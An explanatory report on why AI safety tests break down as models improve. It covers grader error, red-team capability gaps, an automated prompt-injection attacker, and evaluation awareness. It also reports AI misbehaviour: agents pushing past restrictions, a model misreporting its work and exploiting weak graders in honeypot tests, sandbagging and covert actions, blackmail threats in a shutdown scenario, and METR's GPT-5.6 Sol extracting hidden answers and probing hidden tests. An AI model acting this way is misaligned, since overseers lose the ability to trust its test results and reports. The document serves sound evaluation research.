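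Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met an obstacle of this kind. The restrictions had seemed adequate partly because no model had kept trying to get past them. The new model's persistence made it useful, but also meant that the restrictions' past success was no longer good evidence that they were adequate.

OpenAI lacked tests that lasted as long as real tasks and checked where a whole series of actions was leading. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which a short test would not reveal. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better and added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task, then restored limited access. OpenAI chose which incidents to describe and does not give a rate, so its account shows that the gap was real but can't be used to estimate how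 often the model misbehaved.

If copies of a model divide up a harmful job, each copy's part may look harmless even to a careful grader.

### Models that learn after testing

Developers currently fix a model's parameters before release. They may train and test a new version later, but the model does not learn while people use it. Test results therefore describe the model that users get, at least until the next version.

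The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then keeps learning from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting such flaws. Other users object when it refuses a request. Most of them have a good reason for asking, so it learns that giving in is usually right and refuses less often. It might also learn to be more careful when a conversation resembles a test. After six months, the original safety report no longer describes the model people are using.

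If a model keeps learning after it is tested, new learning can overwrite its safety training, because the same parameters store both. Repeating the tests continually would help, but the model could also learn from the tests how to pass them.

The coding assistant is hypothetical. The essay says that the leading models do not yet have this kind of learning at scale, and probably won't for some time. It also distinguishes learning from the memory features that some chatbots already have, which store information about a user without changing the model's parameters. Even so, OpenAI found that users' stored memories made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. A test that starts with an empty memory may therefore be a poor guide to how a model treats someone who has used it for a year.

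### Graders that cannot judge the output

A grader makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some harmful answers and wrongly flags some harmless ones. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how these mistakes affect the reported rate of harm:

reported rate = (share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers flagged × (1 − true rate))

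In their example, attacks succeed against two systems half the time, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. Yet the expected reported success rate is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the grader's errors are mostly missed harm on the first and mostly false alarms on the second.

The same formula shows how a new capability can cause a silent failure. Suppose a new model gives harmful advice three times as often as the last one, but much of it is so technical that the grader does not recognise the harm. The figures below are invented.

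| | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful answers | 10% | 30% |
| Share of harmful answers the grader catches | 90% | 30% |
| Share of harmless answers it flags | 2% | 2% |
| Reported rate | 10.8% | 10.4% |

The new model looks slightly safer. Comparing the grader's judgments with experts' would expose the error, but only if the experts review the new model's answers and are able to judge them. An earlier check on the old model's answers would still show the grader catching 90% of harm.

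Graders can also be too harsh on an unfamiliar model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two automated graders often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models. Most graders are given only the final output, so, as Henry notes, they cannot distinguish sound reasoning from bad reasoning that happened to produce an acceptable answer. Some models also exploit the grader's weaknesses.

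### When the target outgrows the red team

Red-teaming depends on the skill of the attackers. If a model becomes more capable than they are, they may stop finding weaknesses that a better attacker would still find.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, studied this by having language models attack one another. This let them measure attacker and target on the same scale, which is hard to do with human attackers. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. To keep 22 models from refusing to take part, they removed the models' safety training. In more than 500 pairings, an attacker tried to get a target to comply with 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The attackers used two methods that imitate human red-teamers, one of which builds up to the request over several turns. They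 had up to 25 attempts at each request, and the researchers recorded the better method's success rate for each pair.

More capable models were better attackers, and their average success rate rose almost linearly with their benchmark score. As the target's score rose, attack success fell along an S-shaped curve. It fell slowly as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's, about 62%, and then quickly once the target was ahead.

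To describe the curve, the researchers converted each score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and defined the capability gap as the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. The log-odds of a successful attack follow a straight line as this gap changes, with a typical slope of 1.5 and intercept of −0.7 across most targets. They used this line to forecast the results of human red-teaming, assuming a person would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. The line gives the following success rates for a human attacker.

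| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|
| 80% | 62% |
| 89.8% (equal to the human) | 33% |
| 95% | 14% |
| 98% | 4% |

The forecast is useful as a warning, but not as a precise prediction. It uses a general exam score to measure skill at attacking, and relies on the two automated methods to represent what people do. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that human testers learn from experience and can reuse tricks that worked elsewhere. They also found that attackers' success was more closely related to their scores in social sciences than in technical subjects, which suggests that persuasion matters. The forecast leaves out the early Llama models, which were much harder to attack than their capability would predict, probably because of heavy safety training. The February 2026 revision of the paper replaced "laws" in the title with "trends".

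The forecast also assumes that the attacker does not improve, but automated attackers are improving. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model trained mainly for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that another model will read. Training rewarded GPT-Red for making other models fail, and rewarded those models for resisting and completing their tasks. GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. In scenarios from a late 2025 public competition, it succeeded in more cases than human red-teamers had.

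A trained attacker of this kind can keep pace with its targets, which considerably weakens the forecast. But people still choose the kinds of harm GPT-Red tests for, so it does not solve the problem of coverage. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, so a low success rate against that model would be weaker evidence of general safety than the same result from an attacker the model had never faced. Wallace and colleagues partly address this by testing on goals and settings outside the training set.

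Another way to find an attacker as capable as the target is to use the target itself. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) reports that models gave useful explanations of why an attack on them had failed, but either refused to devise a better one or produced weak suggestions. The weak suggestions are consistent with sandbagging, though the experiment could not measure the models' intentions. The best results came from having the target explain the failure and a separate model plan the next attack.

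### What a falling attack rate means

When attacks succeed less often against a new model, the model may be safer or the attackers may have fallen behind. The second effect could be large. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a line that predicts attack success only from the capability gap between attacker and model. If a developer's model improves from 80% to 95% on MMLU-Pro while the human red team stays the same, predicted attack success drops from 62% to 14%. If the attacker improved as much as the model, it would stay at 62%.

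The lower rate is reassuring if the model's real adversaries are people no more skilled than the red team, but less so if they can use AI models of their own. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that developers should retest their existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model, because a system can become easier to attack without changing.

Attack success rates can also be compared only if they measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for one method of attack and 31% for another. The study allowed the first method 392 responses to each request and in effect counted a success if any was harmful, but it allowed the second method only one response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 responses will be harmful.

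They then attacked a small Llama 2 model by sending each harmful request unchanged 50 times, at a setting that makes answers more random. This succeeded for 83% of requests. A large comparison of 17 attack methods had reported 88% for the most successful one against the same model. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the apparent power of elaborate attacks may come from repetition.

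A test that allows one response per request can overstate how much safer a new model is against an attacker who can retry. Suppose the chance of a harmful response falls from 1% to 0.1%. The test shows a tenfold improvement, but someone who can try 392 times would have a 32% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 98%. Automated attackers can easily make repeated attempts, so a single-attempt test is becoming a worse guide to what an adversary could do.

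Some requests in a safety evaluation may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. Models had answered between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. Some were harmless, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Only one of ten requests about political activity clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A more capable model that recognised the harmless requests and answered them would get a worse safety score, even though answering them is sensible.

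Small samples and software errors also add uncertainty. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that most sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 prompts. If attacks succeed on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 42% to 58%. They also found that mishandling blank spaces in the text could reduce an automated attack's success rate by 28%. This mistake produces no error message, and the spaces are often invisible in the output. The risk of this mistake is probably greatest when testers adapt their software to a new model with a different text format, which is also when they most want to know whether the model is safer.

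If a red team gets a model to do something harmful and the result is confirmed, the model has a weakness, whatever the overall success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red-teaming aims only to find such weaknesses, and their criticism does not apply to it. A low attack success rate is weaker evidence, because it supports a claim of safety only if the attackers, the number of attempts, the requests and the grader were all adequate for the model under test.

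## What happens when a model recognises the test?

Testers usually assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. They had little need to defend this assumption while models could not tell the two apart. A model that can tell them apart may behave differently in each, and its score then describes only its behaviour in tests. This can happen even when the tasks are well chosen and the grader is right every time, so the results look normal. This ability, called evaluation awareness, is the clearest case of a new ability making old tests unreliable without causing a visible error.

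OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models are better at noticing artificial data, inconsistent tool responses, and obstacles that seem designed to test something. Newer models may therefore recognise an environment as artificial even if earlier models did not.

Training can also strengthen the ability by accident. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined a stage of its o3 model's training that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Early in that stage, the model remarked in 2% of these tests that it was in an alignment test. By the end it did so in 20.6%, although it had not trained on tests of that kind.

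### Recognising a test and reacting to it

A model can recognise a test, state this in its output, guess what the test measures, and change its behaviour. Testers need to distinguish between these, because evidence of one is often weak evidence of another.

Needham and colleagues measured recognition in 2025 by showing nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. It scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. All nine models labelled too many transcripts as tests, so a model can mistake real use for a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review of the evidence, points out that sorting transcripts is only a proxy, since it does not show what a model recognises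 during its own work. In one case of recognition during a test, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was in and decrypted the answers, as Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes.

The easiest way to find out whether a model has recognised a test is to search its written reasoning for remarks about testing. *Comparative analysis of black box methods for detecting evaluation awareness* found that this method has very low sensitivity and classes the great majority of prompts as not being tests. Tools that measure a model's internal activity detect more. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic found internal signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. A model can also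 be asked afterwards whether it was being tested, but its answer depends heavily on the wording of the question. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* tried 162 versions.

When a model says it has recognised a test, evaluators can see the failure. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. If a model recognised the tests just as often but never said so, the report on it might look ordinary.

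A drop in such remarks is also hard to interpret. In an OpenAI test of whether a model will falsify a log, o3 reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9% of runs at the end of its capabilities training and in 2.7% at release. Over the same period, the share of runs in which it misbehaved fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI does not yet know whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned to stop writing such reasoning down.

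Models can often guess a test's purpose too. Without any hint that a transcript came from a test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified what was being tested 84% of the time, and nearly half the time when the question was open-ended. The purpose a model guesses can affect its behaviour more than recognising the test does. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on a set of requests called FORTRESS. When the model recognised a test, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often if it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than if it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries.

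When a model recognises a test, the result is misleading only if the model changes its behaviour. To detect such a change, testers have to compare what the model does in the test with what it does elsewhere.

### OpenAI's comparison of a test with real use

OpenAI published such a comparison on 3 November 2026. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond when they come across a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task, such as a note asking people not to edit a file. They measured how often six models succeeded in a test of respecting warnings, then measured success in comparable decisions from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

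All six models behaved worse when they knew they were in a test, although the usual worry is that models behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, and did so mistakenly in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. The success rate was 46.1% overall, 61.3% when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when it guessed the opposite purpose, resisting prompt injection. An agent that mistakes a warning for text planted by an attacker has good reason to ignore it.

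These figures alone do not show that the guess caused the behaviour. A confusing scenario might produce both a wrong guess and a bad decision. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the models. Telling them only that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose or the wrong one shifted performance substantially, in opposite directions. This is good evidence that beliefs about a test's purpose can affect its result, and that recognising a test does not always do so.

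The study acknowledges that its test cases matched real ones only roughly and that six models from one developer are a small sample. According to OpenAI, the models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still help to rank models even though it gave the wrong success rate for each.

An error that makes models look worse could later hide a lack of progress. Suppose, to simplify, that a model always guesses either the right purpose or the opposite one. If it guesses right half the time, the success rates above give it a score of 42%. A later model that guesses right 90% of the time would score 57%, even if it treated real warnings exactly as its predecessor did. The 15-point gain would come only from better guessing, but to the developer it would look like an improvement in safety.

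### A very low score for Claude Fable 5.2

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that found an effect in the more worrying direction. The experiment used a honeypot, a test environment with a tempting shortcut, to see whether the model would cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

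| Model | Runs with a shortcut, no added line | Runs with a shortcut, line added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line hardly affected the older model but cut the newer one's rate by about four fifths. Four days before the newer model appeared, peralice had described current models as lacking this kind of sensitivity.

The result casts doubt on a much more reassuring one from a larger honeypot benchmark that peralice's group is developing. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 0% of runs in almost every environment of that benchmark, but two environments with many cheating runs raised its average to about 10%. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30% of runs. At first, peralice thought Anthropic might have solved straightforward cheating of this kind.

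Closer reading of the transcripts suggested otherwise. The grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating although the model's account of its work looked honest, so peralice suspected bugs in the grader. But the grader was right, because the model had reported numbers that differed from those in its code, and the difference materially changed what the solution did. As a control, peralice also gave the model an ordinary programming task that was not designed as a honeypot but had known scoring flaws, and the model exploited them. Overall, Fable 5.2 seemed to misreport its work and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

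A very low score on a honeypot benchmark may therefore mean that the model has stopped taking shortcuts, or that it has become good at recognising where testers look for them. If peralice is right, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 may cheat about equally often in ordinary work, even though Fable 5.2 cheats a third as often on average in the tests.

The evidence is thin, and peralice calls it "very tentative". The work took a couple of days, and the cost of the runs limited the comparison to a single added line, which was unlike anything in normal prompts. Peralice originally described the model as very paranoid in the post's title, but changed the title after a reader's comment raised doubts about that description. The added line reveals a test and also hints that the test is about behaviour, which may be why it had a large effect when Hsu and Arnesen's bare statement had none.

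### What Anthropic's internal readings leave out

Anthropic has looked for evaluation awareness in the internal activity of a sister model, Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed the transcripts from a set of automated behavioural audits, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models.

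This method can detect recognition that a model never mentions. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The objection is strong because the 43% could include transcripts in which the model became more careful, less careful, or merely remarked on the test, which Anthropic's guidelines for Claude explicitly allow. Readers therefore don't know whether to adjust the audit's results up or down for evaluation awareness.

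More testing of the same kind would not supply the missing figure. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

evaluation differential = rate of a behaviour in test-like settings − rate in settings like ordinary use

They prove that an average over both settings cannot reveal this difference. Suppose one model always shows a certain behaviour in test-like settings and never in ordinary ones, while another shows it half the time in both. If testers sample the two settings equally, both models average 50%, and adding more runs doesn't change that. The differential is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second, but testers can find it only by scoring the two settings separately.

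The size of the differential can reverse a decision. In one of their examples, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the developer's limit for real use is 10%, so the model passes on the test result alone. If other evidence indicates that tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the differential is −20 points and the rate in real use is 25%, which is above the limit.

If a model does something dangerous in a test, the result still shows that the model is capable of it, whether or not it recognised the test. The same is true of a successful red-team attack.

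### Does recognition make a model look safer?

Several experiments suggest that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI warned that greater awareness of testing might explain some of the drop. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo said that the training had at least doubled evaluation awareness. Covert actions became more common when researchers suppressed reasoning about being in a test, and rarer when they introduced it. At least some of the 30-fold reduction may therefore occur only in tests.

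NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* describes a similar effect that Anthropic found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a simulated office, the model reads emails revealing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some earlier Claude models had threatened blackmail in this scenario, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. When researchers switched off internal patterns linked to ideas such as "fake" and "fictional", the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This shows that its original perfect record was weaker evidence than it had seemed. It does not prove that the model would blackmail a real person, because switching off those patterns may have affected more than its awareness of the test.

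Other experiments suggest the opposite, that a model can behave worse when it recognises a test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests if it thinks there will be no real consequences. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary use while keeping the same task. The models then gave more honest answers, fewer deceptive ones and more refusals, so the original prompts had made them look worse.

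Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an extreme example, a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. Like a normal model, it refused to help ordinary users with a terrorist plot. However, it could be induced to help when the prompt included a notice that it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. Few developers would release such a model, but the case shows that signs of a test can bring out bad behaviour.

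Recognition may also have no measurable effect. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model answers a survey privately and then must give a copy to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. The test checks whether the model falsifies the copy. During capabilities training, o3 reasoned more and more about oversight and rewards in this test, but its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated without any significant net change. Fable 5.1's behaviour barely changed when its prompt included information about the benchmark.

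Testers cannot apply a standard correction for evaluation awareness. Much of the evidence fits Hsu and Arnesen's explanation that a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the testers want, which differs between models and tests. A high rate of recognition is a reason to measure the effect on behaviour, but it does not by itself show that a model is deceptive.

### Sandbagging and defeat devices

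A low score on a test of a dangerous ability reassures the developer. A model can therefore make itself look safe by sandbagging, which means performing below its ability.

According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report gives two broad motives a model might have for deliberately underperforming on a test. It might be reluctant to behave dishonestly, which would presumably lower its score on a test of how well it can deceive. Or it might have a misaligned motive, such as wanting to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring. People could also instruct a model to underperform.

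OpenAI has observed sandbagging under artificial conditions. It gave o3 a set of questions and told it that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. The model took misaligned actions in 1.7% of samples at the end of capabilities training and in 10.8% in the released version. OpenAI also ran a version of the test in which a score *below* the threshold would block deployment. Across a wide range of definitions, evaluation awareness rose significantly during capabilities training only when the model had a reason to underperform. This suggests that the model's reasoning about evaluation responded to the incentive rather than increasing in all settings. Real tests rarely include a warning that a good score will count against the model, so the 10.8% is not an estimate of how often models sandbag in them. Testers can also practise on models they have trained to sandbag.

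Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, compares sandbagging and related behaviour with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised when a car was on a laboratory test rig and adjusted the engine to produce less pollution. On the road, the cars polluted far more. Regulators call such a component a defeat device. Ferrara proposes that an AI system has one if it meets three conditions:

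- Some property of the input distinguishes the test from real use.
- The system's behaviour changes with that property, and neither the system nor its operator declares the change.
- The system does better on the test's stated criterion than it does in real use.

For sandbagging, the stated criterion is a score low enough for release. The model meets it but defeats the test's purpose, which is to measure what the model can do. A model that refuses a request because it looks like an attack does not meet the definition, since it refuses openly. A model that merely performs worse on unfamiliar inputs does not meet it either. The models in OpenAI's warnings study also do not qualify, because they did worse in the test. Fable 5.2 comes closer, but a single control task is little evidence of how it behaves in real use.

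The comparison is useful because it describes behaviour that outsiders can check without knowing what a model intends. It fits less well when assigning blame. Volkswagen deliberately added its software, whereas Ferrara argues that AI models can acquire similar behaviour from ordinary training. Developers might then be responsible for finding such behaviour even though nobody put it there on purpose.

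### Can a test be both safe and realistic?

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in Volkswagen's emissions by measuring cars on real roads. One car does little harm during such a test, but the equivalent test for an AI model could be dangerous because it would give a model that nobody yet trusts the power to cause serious damage.

*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that testers cannot make a perfectly realistic test, because they have to limit the harm that an untrusted model can do during it. To be useful after release, the model needs some power to affect the world, which also gives it some power to do harm. For instance, a company might let a released model make real payments, but testers would have to use simulated ones. A sufficiently intelligent model could in principle use this difference to tell testing from release. It would only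 need to recognise some of the real situations in which it could do serious harm.

*Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* argues that a misaligned model could pass every test without recognising any of them as tests, as long as it could sometimes recognise real use. A low rate of evaluation awareness is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

Testers also have trouble checking their measures of whether a model knows it is being tested. They would need to know how the model behaves in real use, which they cannot observe before releasing it. They could build a simulated test and a simulated deployment and compare the model's behaviour in them, but both would be tests, and a capable model might recognise both. One reader of the argument suggested making the two simulations easier to tell apart than a real test and real use. If the model still could not distinguish them,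 it probably could not distinguish the real pair. But testers would first have to show that the simulated pair was easier to tell apart, and a signal they had overlooked could make the real pair trivial to distinguish.

Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, as Anthropic asks Claude to do. But testers cannot assume this when they are trying to find out whether a model is trustworthy. As a comment on *A framework for eval awareness* argues, an evaluation of this kind should catch strategic misbehaviour, so it is of no use if it works only on models that never misbehave strategically.

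A more practical reply is to make tests realistic enough for present models, even if perfect realism is impossible. Anthropic rewrote the scenarios in Petri, its automated auditing tool, to make them more plausible and added a classifier that checks for realism. Both changes reduced evaluation awareness across ten models. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task matters more than the realism of the scenario around it. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that replaying real conversations with a new model can bring its evaluation awareness close to the level seen in real use. Infobae notes that inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses can still reveal that the situation is artificial.

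Testers can also intervene inside the model. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to write code in a slightly different style during tests. They then added a fixed pattern to its internal activity, which suppressed its evaluation awareness and made it act as if it were in use. They could confirm that this worked because they had chosen how the model's behaviour would differ between tests and real use. With an ordinary model, testers would not know how it would behave in real use, and it might still recognise the test even if the intervention stopped it from saying so.

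*Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, a follow-up to the original argument, proposes estimating whether a model could recognise a test by having a trusted team of human experts, helped by language models, try to tell the test from real use. If the team failed, a model of roughly human ability would probably fail too. Using people avoids letting an untrusted model probe its surroundings. The follow-up offers this only as a tentative solution and does not extend it to models well beyond human ability, which it predicts will recognise tests.

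## What happens when a model exploits the test or exceeds its range?

A test can stop working even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. The model may be able to do every task in the test, so the score doesn't measure how much more it can do. It may also find a way to score well without doing the tasks as intended.

In 2026, models both cheated on and exceeded the range of one of the best-known measures of AI ability, the time horizon calculated by the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR ran short of hard tasks, which widened the error range and made the problem visible to anyone. It discovered that a model had cheated only because it had looked for cheating.

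### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It indicates how difficult the work is, not how long the model can run unattended. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

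To find out how long each task takes a person, METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took while checking the task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it hires know less of the background than someone doing similar work in their own job, so a "two-hour task" is closer to two hours' work for a new employee.

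The model then attempts the same tasks. METR adjusts the model's tools and setup on a small practice set, runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, and scores the runs automatically. Finally it fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, the curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × (ln h − ln t)

Here b is the steepness of the curve and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. If b is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the curve predicts success on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

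The time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR therefore learns less from six runs of one task than from one run each of six different tasks.

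### Running out of hard tasks

To find the point where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. In January 2026, it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the larger collection as nearly saturated.

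METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The uncertainty was large, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 hours to 55. METR called this result the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When METR added the model to its public chart on 8 May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

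The curve above shows why five tasks are too few. Suppose each takes 16 hours and b is again 1. A model with a horizon of 16 hours would solve 2.5 of the five on average, and one with a horizon of 55 hours would solve 3.9. Luck alone could easily produce a difference of one or two tasks. If a model solved every task in the collection, the data would set no upper limit on its horizon.

As with AISI's cybersecurity horizons, the failure was visible in the error range. METR calculates the range by randomly resampling its data and refitting the curve many times. When only a few failures determine where the curve falls, leaving out one or two of them changes the estimate a lot, so the range widens even if no one suspects a problem.

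In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) thinks this result did much to create the impression that progress was accelerating. But the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, so its lower end was below the estimate for GPT-5.2. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

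A saturated test can still show that a model is at least moderately capable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because METR more often has to guess the human times for long tasks, but still judged a January forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026 to be much too conservative. Similarly, if a developer required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above eight hours, the result for Mythos Preview would be enough to require them, though it could not show that the model was below a 40-hour limit.

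Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview reached the ceiling only because METR's headline figure requires just 50% success. At 80% or 95%, the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement. He is right, and this matters to anyone who wants to rely on a model at work. In the example above, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours, a length for which METR has more tasks. But an attacker who can retry does not need reliability, so a test that measures only reliable performance could miss the risk.

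Some problems with the time horizon measure do not widen its error range. METR's formula assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A reader who saw the first increase would have overestimated how much the model had improved, and a narrow error range would not have shown this. In March 2026, METR also found a mistake in a statistical setting that had affected its published measurements, and corrected it.

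### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests used to score its work.

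METR had to decide how to count these runs, and the choice changed the result enormously.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

None of the three ways of handling runs in which the model cheated gives a reliable answer. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Counting them as failures assumes it could not have done the work honestly, when it may have cheated because that was easier. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks METR most needed, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust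 measurement.

The standard method has strict rules for giving credit, but it produces the lowest estimate of what the model can do, which makes it the least cautious basis for a safety decision. A developer with a limit of 50 hours would have cleared the model using the standard estimate and stopped it using either of the others.

The confidence intervals don't reflect this problem, because they show only how much the estimate might vary by chance once METR has chosen a treatment. The interval of 5 to 40 hours excludes both of the other estimates, so someone who saw only the first row of the table would think the estimate was much more certain than it was.

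### What a less careful pipeline would report

METR found the cheating through checks it does after the runs finish. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, people flag others by hand, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, although in theory the runs need only about a day.

A pipeline without these checks would have recorded only passes and failures. Its automatic grader would have marked a successful cheat as a pass, because the cheat was meant to satisfy the grader. The software would have fitted one curve and reported one horizon, with no sign that the result depended on how cheating was treated.

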